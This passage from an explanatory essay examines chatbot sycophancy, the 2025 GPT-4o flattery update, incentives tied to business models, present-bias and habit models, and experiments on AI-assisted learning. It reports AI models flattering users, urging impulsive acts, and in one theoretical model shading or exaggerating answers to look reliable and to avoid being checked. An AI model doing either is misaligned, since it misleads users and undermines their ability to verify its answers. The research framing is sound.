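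These results show that people can prefer the response that makes them less conciliatory, but Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation, so we can't tell whether anyone was worse off a month later. Some of the quarrels may not have been worth mending, and where an apology was due, part of the loss falls on the other person and is an ordinary externality. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from people disliking criticism and being moved by it.

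Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". This suggests that many of them misjudged the advice rather than recognising it as flattery and giving in to it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar pattern in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the user will come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the assistant, or let it take personal decisions and actions for them. Over 95% of the larger model's grades were within one step of human graders' on a four-step scale.

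Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Milder cases were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, approval depended on the kind of harm. It was well below average where users had acted, or made a moral judgement, against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message that the assistant drafted and then regretted it. Approval was above average where users had apparently adopted a false belief.

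This fits the idea that people mark a conversation down only for harms they have noticed. But the low ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because graders identified the harm partly by expressions of regret, and people who voice regret in a conversation will tend to rate it badly. People who regretted a message later and never went back to say so would not be counted. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

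Sharma and colleagues also tested whether these preferences carry over into training. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which responses people will favour, and use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues had Claude draft 3,600 test conversations and selected the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. They then had Claude generate up to 32 responses to each, and kept the one that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest. If the model gave disempowering answers higher scores, choosing from more candidates should have produced more of them. The rate of disempowering answers barely changed. The preference model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' liking for such answers, but it did not discourage them either.

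### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

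OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company described this as an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

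Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode supports the claim that immediate feedback can favour flattery, but it also shows that people sometimes notice. The company recognised the problem within three days of starting the rollout, partly through user feedback. Flattery this blatant is easy to spot, but a smaller shift towards flattery might have passed the same trial and remained in the product.

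A second episode showed how attached some people had become to GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew several older models from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reported that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a public question session with OpenAI's staff. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers, a decision that *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked to users cancelling their subscriptions. Soon afterwards, VentureBeat reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

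OpenAI gave its own explanation in early 2026, when it announced that it would retire GPT-4o after all. In a passage that ITPro quotes, the company said some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It also said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant is.

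By then only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, some of whom spoke of loving the model. The company had restored it only for paying customers, so the share of those customers who chose it was higher.

The August backlash is hard to interpret as evidence of an internality. OpenAI had already withdrawn the sycophantic April update, so its customers were not asking for that version back. Their request, sometimes made with money at stake, was also closer to a planned choice than to a lapse of self-control. Some may have been dependent on the model, and others may have found it better for writing fiction. Counting complaints or cancellations does not distinguish the two groups.

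### Which business models reward time?

Kleinberg and colleagues left profit out to show that good intentions are not enough. Real companies need revenue, and how they earn it affects how much they gain from an extra hour of use.

A company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing directly from extra use. In August 2025, VentureBeat listed flat monthly prices of $20 for ChatGPT Plus and $200 for Pro. Every reply uses computing power, so an extra hour of chatting costs the company money, but it needs customers to renew. Companion apps such as Replika also sell subscriptions, and their customers may renew mainly because of emotional attachment.

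In the model, system 2 chooses whether to use the product at all, so it largely makes the decision to subscribe. Renewals should therefore be a better guide to welfare than hours of use. But subscriptions usually renew automatically, and present-biased people put off cancelling because it is a small chore with a delayed benefit.

Developers who build products on a company's model typically pay for the amount of text it processes, so longer conversations bring the company more revenue. In one of Shirali's examples, an engineer wants a quick answer from a chatbot that charges for each call, but the company earns more from a slow one. Competition limits this incentive, since business customers can compare bills and switch. A business that pays these usage fees to run a companion app, but charges its own users a flat price, has a reason to keep conversations short.

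Advertising is the source of revenue most closely tied to time spent, because a longer session leaves room for more adverts. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It said it would not optimise the product for time spent. Even so, adverts give the company a financial reason to value extra use by people who pay little or nothing. Without adverts, that extra use would only add to its costs.

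Under each of these arrangements, a company earns money from renewals, text or attention, and flattery helps only to the extent that it brings those. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little incentive to reduce it. The April rollback is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI withdrew a model that its trial users had liked, but only after the flattery had become conspicuous.

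### Flattery with no reward for agreement

Sycophancy might survive even if companies stopped using ratings and engagement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model where the company gains nothing from agreement and wants only to look as reliable as it advertises.

Suppose a company advertises that its model is excellent at mathematics. A user who asks it about tax law does not know how good it is at that, and judges it partly by its answer. The model combines the user's initial expectation with its own evidence to reach a best estimate. This estimate should stay close to the user's expectation if the evidence is weak, but will often be far from it if the evidence is strong. An answer far from what the user expected is therefore a sign of reliability, so a weak model can look stronger by exaggerating.

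In one of their examples, the advertised model would move 97% of the way from the user's expectation to what its evidence indicates, while the actual model's evidence justifies moving only 30% of the way. If nobody checks answers, the company does best by multiplying every departure from the user's expectation by about 1.8. If the user expects 10 and the model's honest estimate is 20, the model reports 28. If users check a random quarter of answers, the best multiplier falls to about 1.19 and the model reports 21.9. Checking every answer reduces the exaggeration further but never removes it.

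The result can reverse when people check surprising answers more often than expected ones. A check tends to expose a weak model, because its answers are further from the truth. The company therefore gains by moving its answers towards what the user expects, which makes a check less likely. Cheng and Reshidi modelled a case in which users rarely check unsurprising answers and check very surprising ones about a quarter of the time. The best policy for the company was to shift about 85% of answers towards what the user believed and exaggerate the rest.

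The model also predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic. Sycophancy fades where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised, and also where it is very weak, because it then has to exaggerate to hide its weakness. Cheng and Reshidi cite earlier work in which language models gave in to a user's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. That fits a theory based on varying reliability, but it also fits a simpler one in which language models give in when they are unsure.

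There is no direct evidence yet that companies shape answers this way, deliberately or through training. The model covers estimates of fact, whereas much of the sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured was approval of what people had done. If the mechanism is real, though, removing thumbs-up ratings from training would not eliminate it.

It would also mean that sycophancy can arise even when users have no self-control problem. Checking an answer takes effort now and brings benefits later, so present bias could lead people to check too little. But a perfectly patient person may also have good reason to check mainly the surprising answers. Cheng and Reshidi give the example of someone who takes the blame for an error only if it led them to depart from the status quo.

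## Which harms does the model predict that users will fail to count?

A late-night conversation leaves the user tired for one morning, but many of the other harms that people fear from chatbots take longer to appear. Each time somebody uses a chatbot instead of practising a skill or ringing a friend, the skill or the friendship may weaken only slightly, but the person is worse off every later time they need it. Economists call a quantity that builds up or runs down like this a stock. Adding a stock to the model of a single act shows how a series of acts that each bring a small benefit can leave the person worse off overall.

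### Thirty minutes now, forty minutes later

Suppose an analyst writes one report a week, and handing one to a chatbot saves 30 minutes. The missed practice adds one minute to each of the next 40 reports, whether the analyst writes them or checks the chatbot's drafts. When planning ahead, the analyst would choose to write the report, because 40 minutes outweigh 30. In the moment, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, the 40 minutes count as only 28, so the analyst hands the report over.

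If the analyst always hands the report over, the chatbot saves 30 minutes on the first one, 29 on the second and nothing on the 31st. From the 41st onwards, each report takes 10 minutes longer than it would have if the analyst had never used the chatbot. In a six-month trial, the chatbot would save time on every report. The running total of time saved stays above zero until the 82nd report, more than a year and a half after the start, and past handovers will then still add 820 minutes to later reports. Every week, writing the next report unaided would take 30 minutes longer than handing it over but save 40 minutes later, which the analyst again counts as 28, so the analyst keeps using the chatbot.

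O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, built a general version of this model:

kₜ₊₁ = γkₜ + aₜ

Here k is the stock of past use, a is 1 if the person uses the product in that period and 0 if they don't, and γ (gamma) is the share of the stock that survives to the next period. In the simplest case, past use lowers wellbeing by ρk if the person uses the product again and by (ρ + σ)k if they go without. The ρ (rho) part is the internality, the damage that past use does either way. The σ (sigma) part is the habit, which makes going without more unpleasant as the stock grows. If b is the immediate benefit and δ is again 1, the person uses the product when:

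b + σk ≥ β × (future cost of one more use)

With ρ = 1 minute, σ = 0 and γ = 0.975, the future harm is 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + … = 40 minutes. This is the analyst's case, except that the harm fades gradually instead of stopping after 40 reports.

The future cost also depends on what people expect to do later, and foreseeing their own behaviour can lead them to a worse choice. Suppose that handing over a report saves only 25 minutes, and that ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2, so a fifth of the lost minute matters only when the analyst works alone. A naive analyst who has not yet used the chatbot expects to write all the later reports alone, counts the future cost of 40 minutes as 28, and writes the report alone. A sophisticated analyst foresees handing over every later report, which lowers the future cost to 32 minutes. The analyst counts this as 22.4 and hands over the report. This is still a mistake by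 the planning self's standard, because the 32 minutes lost exceed the 25 saved.

O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the pessimism effect. Sophistication can also help, because some people resist now so that they won't have the habit later. In their model, when temptation is strongest early in life, only people who are at least partly naive suffer severe harm. A temporary temptation, such as one that follows a divorce or a death, can start an addiction in anybody, but only naive people suffer severe harm from it. Somebody who turns to a companion chatbot after a bereavement and keeps meaning to give it up next month would be an example of a naive person facing a temporary temptation.

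### What makes a cost easy to miss

The analyst is likely to overlook the cost because it comes later, builds up in small steps and is hard to trace to any one report, while the relief comes at once. Present bias explains only the part that concerns timing, and it explains less of that than one might expect. Rabin (2011), in *Healthy Habits*, points out that present bias marks down all future moments equally, so 10 units of harm count as 7 whether they arrive tomorrow or in ten years. Present bias alone therefore gives no reason to expect people to neglect a slow loss of skill more than a bad night's sleep. (Under a true hyperbola, the gap between plan and choice would be wider for distant harms.)

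Small steps matter if people ignore costs below a certain size. An analyst with β = 0.7 hands over the report by mistake only when doing so saves between 28 and 40 minutes. An analyst who treats one lost minute as nothing will hand it over even to save five minutes, which is a much larger mistake. Present bias should therefore produce errors mainly in close decisions, while inattention can produce them even when the costs far exceed the benefits.

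People also have little chance to learn from a harm that is hard to trace. After two years the analyst may notice that reports take longer, but could attribute this to harder reports or to age.

Rabin argues that habits need not make present bias worse. A teenager may be less likely to try a drug they know is addictive than an equally pleasant one that isn't, because the addiction is an extra reason to avoid it. Projection bias removes this protection because people no longer see the habit as a drawback. Rabin suspects that projection bias is the larger error behind bad habits, but notes that there is little good evidence on how well people predict long-term changes in their tastes.

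A large hidden harm can arise even without present bias. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who hands over more work whenever the assistant outperforms them. Practice builds the learner's skill, and handing work over erodes it. In the long run, the learner either becomes highly skilled and works alone, or loses the skill and hands over everything. Suppose that the assistant and the learner both start at 0.5 on a skill scale from 0 to 1. At the rate of skill loss in the paper's main illustrations, the learner keeps improving if they begin by handing over less than a third of their tasks, and loses the skill if they begin with more.

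This learner looks only at current results. With a better assistant, more learners lose their skill, because the assistant outperforms them for longer. But each loses less performance, since somebody who hands over everything performs exactly as well as the assistant. On the model's scale, where a perfect performer has a loss of 0, the loss is 0.25 with an assistant at 0.5 and 0.01 with one at 0.9. The harm from lost skill therefore depends heavily on how good the assistant is and on whether people will always have access to it.

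### Six possible harms

| Harm | Immediate benefit | Delayed cost | Does the model predict neglect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The task takes less time or effort | Later tasks go more slowly or less well | Yes, and small steps make it worse |
| Weakened relationships | Company without having to arrange anything or compromise | Friends drift away and become harder to contact | Yes, if chatting replaces time with people |
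| Lost sleep and time | One more reply | Tiredness and unfinished work the next day | Yes, through present bias, though the cost is easy to notice |
| Dependence | Relief from effort, boredom or worry | Going without becomes harder | Yes, mainly through projection bias and naivety |
| Poor decisions after flattery | Approval | A quarrel, a bad investment or a missed correction | Partly: many users may simply believe the flattery |
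| Unwarranted confidence | A feeling of having understood | Mistakes when the person has to work alone | Yes in the broad sense, but present bias adds little |

Lost sleep is the harm most clearly attributable to present bias. People feel the effects within hours, and nearly everybody knows what causes them, so ignorance is unlikely to be why people keep staying up. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants who received the payment or the time limits reported losing less sleep to their phones and being less likely to use them longer than intended.

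Lost skill is much harder to notice. Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), and all but one used language models. One student had relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming and noticed the lost skill only on reaching a problem they did not understand well enough to describe to the chatbot. After two hours of failed prompts, the student learned the operation from documentation and videos in thirty minutes. By then they had forgotten how to set up a basic data table. Twenty of the 36 described some loss of ability, but interviews cannot measure how much. Many also felt that they had to keep up with colleagues who used the tools. A student may therefore take the loss of skill fully into account and still use the tools, because of competition rather than poor self-control.

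Children may be especially exposed. Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, model a pupil who gets the same grade whether they or a chatbot did the homework. The pupil has stocks of knowledge, judgment and "discipline", the capacity for hard mental work. Losing discipline makes later effort more unpleasant, so the pupil has more reason to give the next assignment to the chatbot. Wei and Zhou assume that present bias is strongest in the youngest children, but say that their main result does not need it. They also assume that replacing a child's effort does damage, so the model can show how such damage would spread but not that it occurs.

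Lost skill can lead to dependence, though the two can also occur separately. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults linked dependence on chatbots to constant use, efficiency and delegation, and some felt their abilities fading. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a possible mechanism, in which each task a person hands over makes unaided effort feel harder. This effect corresponds to σ in the stock model.

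A harmful habit should become harder to give up while the pleasure fades. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports something similar among 114 people followed for more than a year. Their average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while both their positive and negative attitudes to AI weakened. But the average was still close to the minimum, and feelings about any new tool may fade as it becomes familiar.

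Whether a chatbot harms a relationship depends largely on what it replaces. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) lists loneliness as a possible result of a world with advanced assistants, and emotional support as a possible benefit. An evening with a chatbot weakens a friendship only if the person would otherwise have spent some of it with the friend. If they would have watched television, there may be no delayed harm. Where a friendship does suffer, it can behave like the stock in the model, since one missed call matters little but ringing somebody after a year of silence is awkward.

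Flattery can lead to bad decisions in two ways. A user who mistakes flattery for honest advice does not know that there is a harm to weigh. But people can also enjoy flattery that they recognise as insincere, according to research on computer-generated praise reviewed in *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Present bias fits this second case better, because the user suspects that candid criticism would help them later but asks for approval now. The paper also points out that chatbots usually flatter people in private, so no bystander is there to show doubt.

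Unwarranted confidence is a separate harm from dependence. *Brainrot* (2026) defines over-reliance as delegating tasks at the expense of one's own capabilities, and overconfidence as trusting a system beyond what it can do. People can also become too confident in themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), talking to a chatbot helped people judge news stories at the time but did not make them better at judging stories alone, and may have given them false confidence. People who believe a tool has taught them something have no reason to want limits on it. They might discover their mistake by taking a test without the chatbot, but more self-control would not help.

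### Where the model predicts little neglect

The model predicts that users will count errors they notice at once, because the harm comes at the same time as the benefit. All but one of the students Viana and colleagues interviewed had encountered made-up output, and most changed what they did in response. Thirty-one checked answers elsewhere, and 22 stopped using the chatbot for particular tasks. One stopped using it to find research papers because sorting real papers from fake ones took as long as an ordinary search. A company could see this kind of harm in its data as bad ratings or falling use.

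Uses that cause no later harm create no internality, however often people return to them. Asking for a recipe or a menu translation usually has no lasting effect, and losing a skill does not harm someone who will never need it. One student in the interviews used a chatbot to prepare for unfamiliar errands in English, such as opening a bank account, and needed it less as their English improved.

Harm to other people is an externality, even when the user ignores it. Gruber and Köszegi's research on smoking drew partly on birth records that showed whether mothers had smoked. The damage to a mother's own lungs is an internality, while the damage to her baby is an externality. Similarly, if a chatbot encourages somebody to send a cruel message, the model covers the sender's later regret but not the recipient's distress. A person with perfect self-control might still send the message, so tools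 that help people keep to their plans would not necessarily protect the recipient.

The model also predicts that users will undervalue some helpful assistants. A chatbot that makes students attempt a problem before it helps them requires effort now and brings the benefit later. Present-biased students are therefore likely to use it less than they planned to, and may rate it badly. If a company used return visits to compare this chatbot with one that helps immediately, it could drop the more useful one.

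### Signs that would confirm the model

Present bias should leave four signs in people's behaviour:

- They use the chatbot more than they would have chosen in advance.
- They forecast their own use wrongly, usually too low.
- They want limits on their later use.
- They choose differently for tomorrow than for now.

Few people will show all four, since naive people see no need for a limit and fully sophisticated people forecast correctly. Demand for limits is as hard to interpret with chatbots as with phones and games. Viana and colleagues found that every chatbot user they interviewed had set some boundary on their own use, but people also avoid using chatbots for sensitive or important matters because of concerns about privacy or accuracy.

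These signs can be hard to interpret. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group of people whether they would prefer to do very simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, alone or with a chatbot. This group chose the chatbot for 33% of tasks, while another group, who actually did the tasks, used it for 47%. Because the two groups were different people, the gap cannot show that anyone used the chatbot more than they had intended.

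Mistaken beliefs probably played a part too. In a further experiment, people expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. This could explain why people used a chatbot for trivial sums. It does not easily explain the gap between 33% and 47%, because the people who overestimated the savings were, like the first group, only imagining the tasks. Present bias could explain the gap, since effort matters more to people when they are about to make it. People may also have been embarrassed to admit that they would need help with 27 plus 56.

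The most direct test is to let the same person choose twice. Rabin describes an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack a week ahead and could change their minds when it arrived. Of those who had chosen a healthy snack, 44% switched to an unhealthy one, while only 3% switched the other way. If the workers had simply been fickle, we would expect more switching in both directions.

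A similar design can separate present bias from projection bias. In another experiment that Rabin recounts, 13 long-term heroin addicts said how much money they would give up for an extra dose of a medicine that reduces craving. They would give up $15 more for a dose the same day than for one five days later, which suggests present bias. They would also give up $25 more when asked before their regular dose than after it, although they would be in the same state when they received the extra dose. That suggests projection bias, because their craving when they answered affected how much they expected to want the dose later.

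For chatbots, researchers could ask people on Monday whether they want a candid or a flattering assistant on Tuesday, then let them switch when Tuesday's conversation begins. If people are present-biased, more of them should switch to the flattering assistant than away from it. People who mistake flattery for good advice would choose the flattering assistant on both days.

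## Do learners take shortcuts with AI that they know will cost them?

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, October 2025) reports on a 12-week online training programme for 216 chess players who had trained at a club for a year or more. They presumably wanted to get better at chess, so they had a reason to resist shortcuts. The players, about half of whom were 18 or younger, played at home against a chess engine set to their own level, alongside their usual lessons with a coach.

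The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the two versions of the programme. In both, an alert appeared when an especially good move was available, without revealing the move. After the player moved, the software either confirmed that they had found it or showed and explained the move they had missed. The only difference was that one version, given to a randomly chosen group, also had a button that revealed the best move whenever the player wanted it.

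After 12 weeks, the players without the button had improved by 64% and those with it by 30%, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. There was still a gap in tests some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The button at first helped people play better in the training games, but by the end the group without it had caught up in those games too.

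Players with the button asked for about 5 moves per game in the first week and 11 in the last, or one in every three or four moves. In follow-up interviews, they said they understood that overusing it would hurt their learning. One said that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many also said that pressing the button reduced their sense of accomplishment.

Asking for help harmed players when the position was challenging but within their ability, and made little difference when it was trivial or hopelessly difficult. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study were harmed less by having the help button, but stronger players were harmed no less than beginners.

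Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that alone would have reduced the 64% gain to about 49%. Their actual gain was 30%, so they probably learned less from each game as well.

The button reduced how much players improved, but it did not make anybody worse at chess. Glessmer (2026) points out in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, a blog post on the experiment, that both groups improved more than players who took no part in the study.

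### Self-control, habit or fatigue?

Poulidis and Hamsa Bastani both describe the result as a failure of self-regulation. The players' statements support this, but they were interviewed after the training, and some may have recognised the harm only after weeks of pressing the button. Players could also have known about the harm without thinking it outweighed the benefit. The website had a leaderboard that ranked players partly on performance, so revealing a move could immediately improve their standing as well as save effort.

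The best hint of a conflict between plans and actions comes from a survey question about future training. 40% of the players with the button said they would prefer no tips at all, more than chose any other option. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid temptation. But the choice was hypothetical, and "no tips" would also have removed the automatic alerts. Some of these players may also have found tips annoying.

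Present bias also does not easily explain why requests doubled. A person with a fixed β should overuse the button about as much in the first week as in the twelfth. Habit could explain the increase if each revealed move made working out the next one more unpleasant. So could fatigue or boredom with a long programme, or players gradually discovering how useful the button was.

A few changes to the experiment would help to separate these explanations:

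- To look for present bias, researchers could ask players the day before a game how many moves they want to be able to reveal, and enforce that limit for a random half. If the others regularly revealed more than they had chosen, they would be departing from their own plans.
- To look for habit, researchers could take the button away from some players for two weeks and then return it. If habit had caused the increase, these players should start again at a lower rate and build up. If present bias alone were responsible, they should return to their old rate at once.
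- To look for fatigue, researchers could compare the first and last games of a long session. Tired players should press the button more as the session goes on and less after a day's rest. A present-biased player would overuse it even when fresh.

More than one explanation may be right, as in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

### Ten minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, tested whether a much shorter period of help than the chess players' three months could affect people's willingness to work alone. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. One group worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the other worked alone. In the fractions experiments, the assistant already had each problem and its solution,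 so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everybody the same three final problems, which they could solve or skip.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI / without AI | Effect size | Skipped, after AI / without AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 307 people analysed | 57% / 73% | −0.42 | 20% / 11% | 0.25 |
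| Fractions again, 585 people | 71% / 77% | −0.19 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The effect sizes are differences in standard deviations. The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions, including those for failing an attention check, removed 41 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, which probably left more weak students in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared, and the effect on correct answers fell by more than half. The evidence that people gave up more often is even weaker for fractions but clearer for reading.

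In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This suggests that copying answers lowered scores, but people chose how to use the assistant. The 12% who said they never used it solved 89%, well above the control group, although both had practised without AI. Some of the gap between copiers and the rest therefore probably reflects differences between the people themselves, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the easy initial test.

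These experiments show that a few minutes of help can do harm soon afterwards, but not that anybody knowingly accepted this harm, because participants had no warning of the final problems. They also had little reason to care, since they received a flat payment of about $3 however many problems they solved. A commenter on Glessmer's post objected that this rewarded finishing quickly. A participant who copied every answer may have been doing what they would have planned in advance to do.

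An earlier study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), found a similar harm in schools. High-school students in Turkey who had access to GPT-4 while practising mathematics solved more practice problems, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than the control group on a later exam without it. A second version, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, largely avoided the harm. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had tried to use ordinary GPT-4 as a "crutch". The students may have done so from weakness of will, but they may also have thought that following a worked solution was a good way to learn.

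### When AI helps people learn

Other students have learned more with AI than without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the computer labs allowed AI and provided a ChatGPT account, and half banned it. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students from the AI labs scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than students from the other labs, who averaged 56.3%. About a week later, they still scored 5.1 points higher on new questions, also a gap of 0.27 standard deviations because scores varied less.

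Students from the AI labs also broke the rules of the first test more often, for example by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain at most about a third of the immediate gain.

The students did not see AI as a harmful temptation, at least for this task. Those who had worked without it thought it would have raised their scores by 25 points, about five times the actual effect. Those who had used it guessed 3.8 points, which was close to the actual effect. When asked about AI and learning in general, most students who gave reasons named both a benefit and a harm, and many said the effect depended on how a person used AI.

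Their view may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Contractor and Reyes had a language model read the students' ChatGPT conversations. About half of the AI users had mainly asked it to explain things, and a third had mainly asked it to do the work. Those who delegated the work wrote essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's while they had AI, but no better when they wrote unaided a week later. In the later test, the estimated gain was 0.29 standard deviations for students who had sought explanations and 0.19 for those who had delegated. These estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference, and students had again chosen how to use AI.

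Contractor and Reyes combined their results with those of 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from designs that used it as a coach. The school and chess studies fit this pattern, because the harm came from revealed solutions, while the hints in one study and the alerts in the other left students to find the answer.

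Even a good explanation from a chatbot can replace work that helps people learn. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which people learned moderately more when teachers or software prompted them to explain their own reasoning. A chatbot that explains every step could leave learners no chance to do this.

Students at home can also finish early and do something else. In the Middlebury lab there was little else to do, so both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, and students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes therefore caution that their result measures learning per unit of time and that widespread use of AI might still reduce learning overall. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that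 it does. The study examined 3.2 million learning interactions over ten years on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Unlike the laboratory experiment, it did not assign AI to students at random, but it does capture what students do when they decide how long to study.

A week may also be too short to see the whole effect. Contractor and Reyes cite two other experiments with delayed tests, one on writing cover letters after 24 hours and one on modifying code after a week. Both found gains of 0.41 standard deviations. But in the experiment Dolan (2026) describes in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*, students who had studied with AI remembered less several weeks later.

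A student who saves an hour and learns slightly less has not necessarily made a mistake, even by their own standards. The chess study comes closest to showing a mistake because its participants had joined the programme to improve and said they were undermining that aim. Most of the other studies measure how much people learned but not what they had intended to learn.

### When resisting is hard work

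People can also lose skills because someone else decides how they work. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who sets how much AI a worker uses over time, when sustained use can erode the worker's expertise. If the decision-maker is an employer, the worker may lose skill without having a self-control problem. In Fudenberg and Levine's model of junior researchers, by contrast, the conflict is entirely within one person.

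In each period, the researcher chooses between a short project, which yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long project, which yields more but only in the next period. G is the present value of success on the long project. An unskilled researcher succeeds at either project with probability, say, 0.4 when working alone and 0.8 when handing the work to AI. Working alone on either project lets the researcher become skilled, after which they always succeed. They learn nothing from work they hand to AI.

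Resisting temptation again lowers the value of a choice by the square of the immediate payoff given up, multiplied by a constant, α. Suppose α = 0.8 and G = 1.5. Without AI, the short project is worth 0.4. The long project is worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, but choosing it means resisting an immediate payoff of 0.4, which lowers its value by 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128, to 0.472. This is still more than 0.4, so the researcher chooses the long project.

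When AI becomes available, the best immediate payoff rises to 0.8. Doing the short project alone now means giving up 0.4, at a cost of 0.128. Doing the long project alone means giving up the full 0.8, at a cost of 0.512:

| Choice | Value without AI on offer | Value with AI on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Short project, alone | 0.4 | 0.272 |
| Long project, alone | 0.472 | 0.088 |
| Short project, by AI | – | 0.8 |
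| Long project, by AI | – | 0.688 |

An impatient researcher will take the 0.8 and hand the short project to AI. Fudenberg and Levine call this "discouragement", because without AI the same person would have attempted the long project. If α were below 0.625, an impatient researcher would instead give the long project to AI, keeping the ambitious goal but missing the practice. Fudenberg and Levine call this "blowing off".

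A patient researcher looks beyond this period. Once skilled, they can earn 1 per period from short projects, and AI no longer tempts them because they do better without it. With a discount factor of 0.9, and G still at 1.5, the average value of working alone now and being skilled afterwards is:

0.1 × 0.272 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 0.927

This is more than the 0.8 per period from using AI, so the researcher doesn't use it. (The same holds for any discount factor above about 0.73.) But among the unaided options, the short project now comes out ahead, 0.272 to 0.088. Having the AI available has changed which project the researcher does, even though they never use it. Fudenberg and Levine call this a "reversal".

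In this example, the researcher's payoff falls from 0.472 to 0.272 for only one period, and they become skilled as quickly as they would have without AI. Someone who takes years to become skilled would face the temptation for much longer.

### Why present bias cannot produce a reversal

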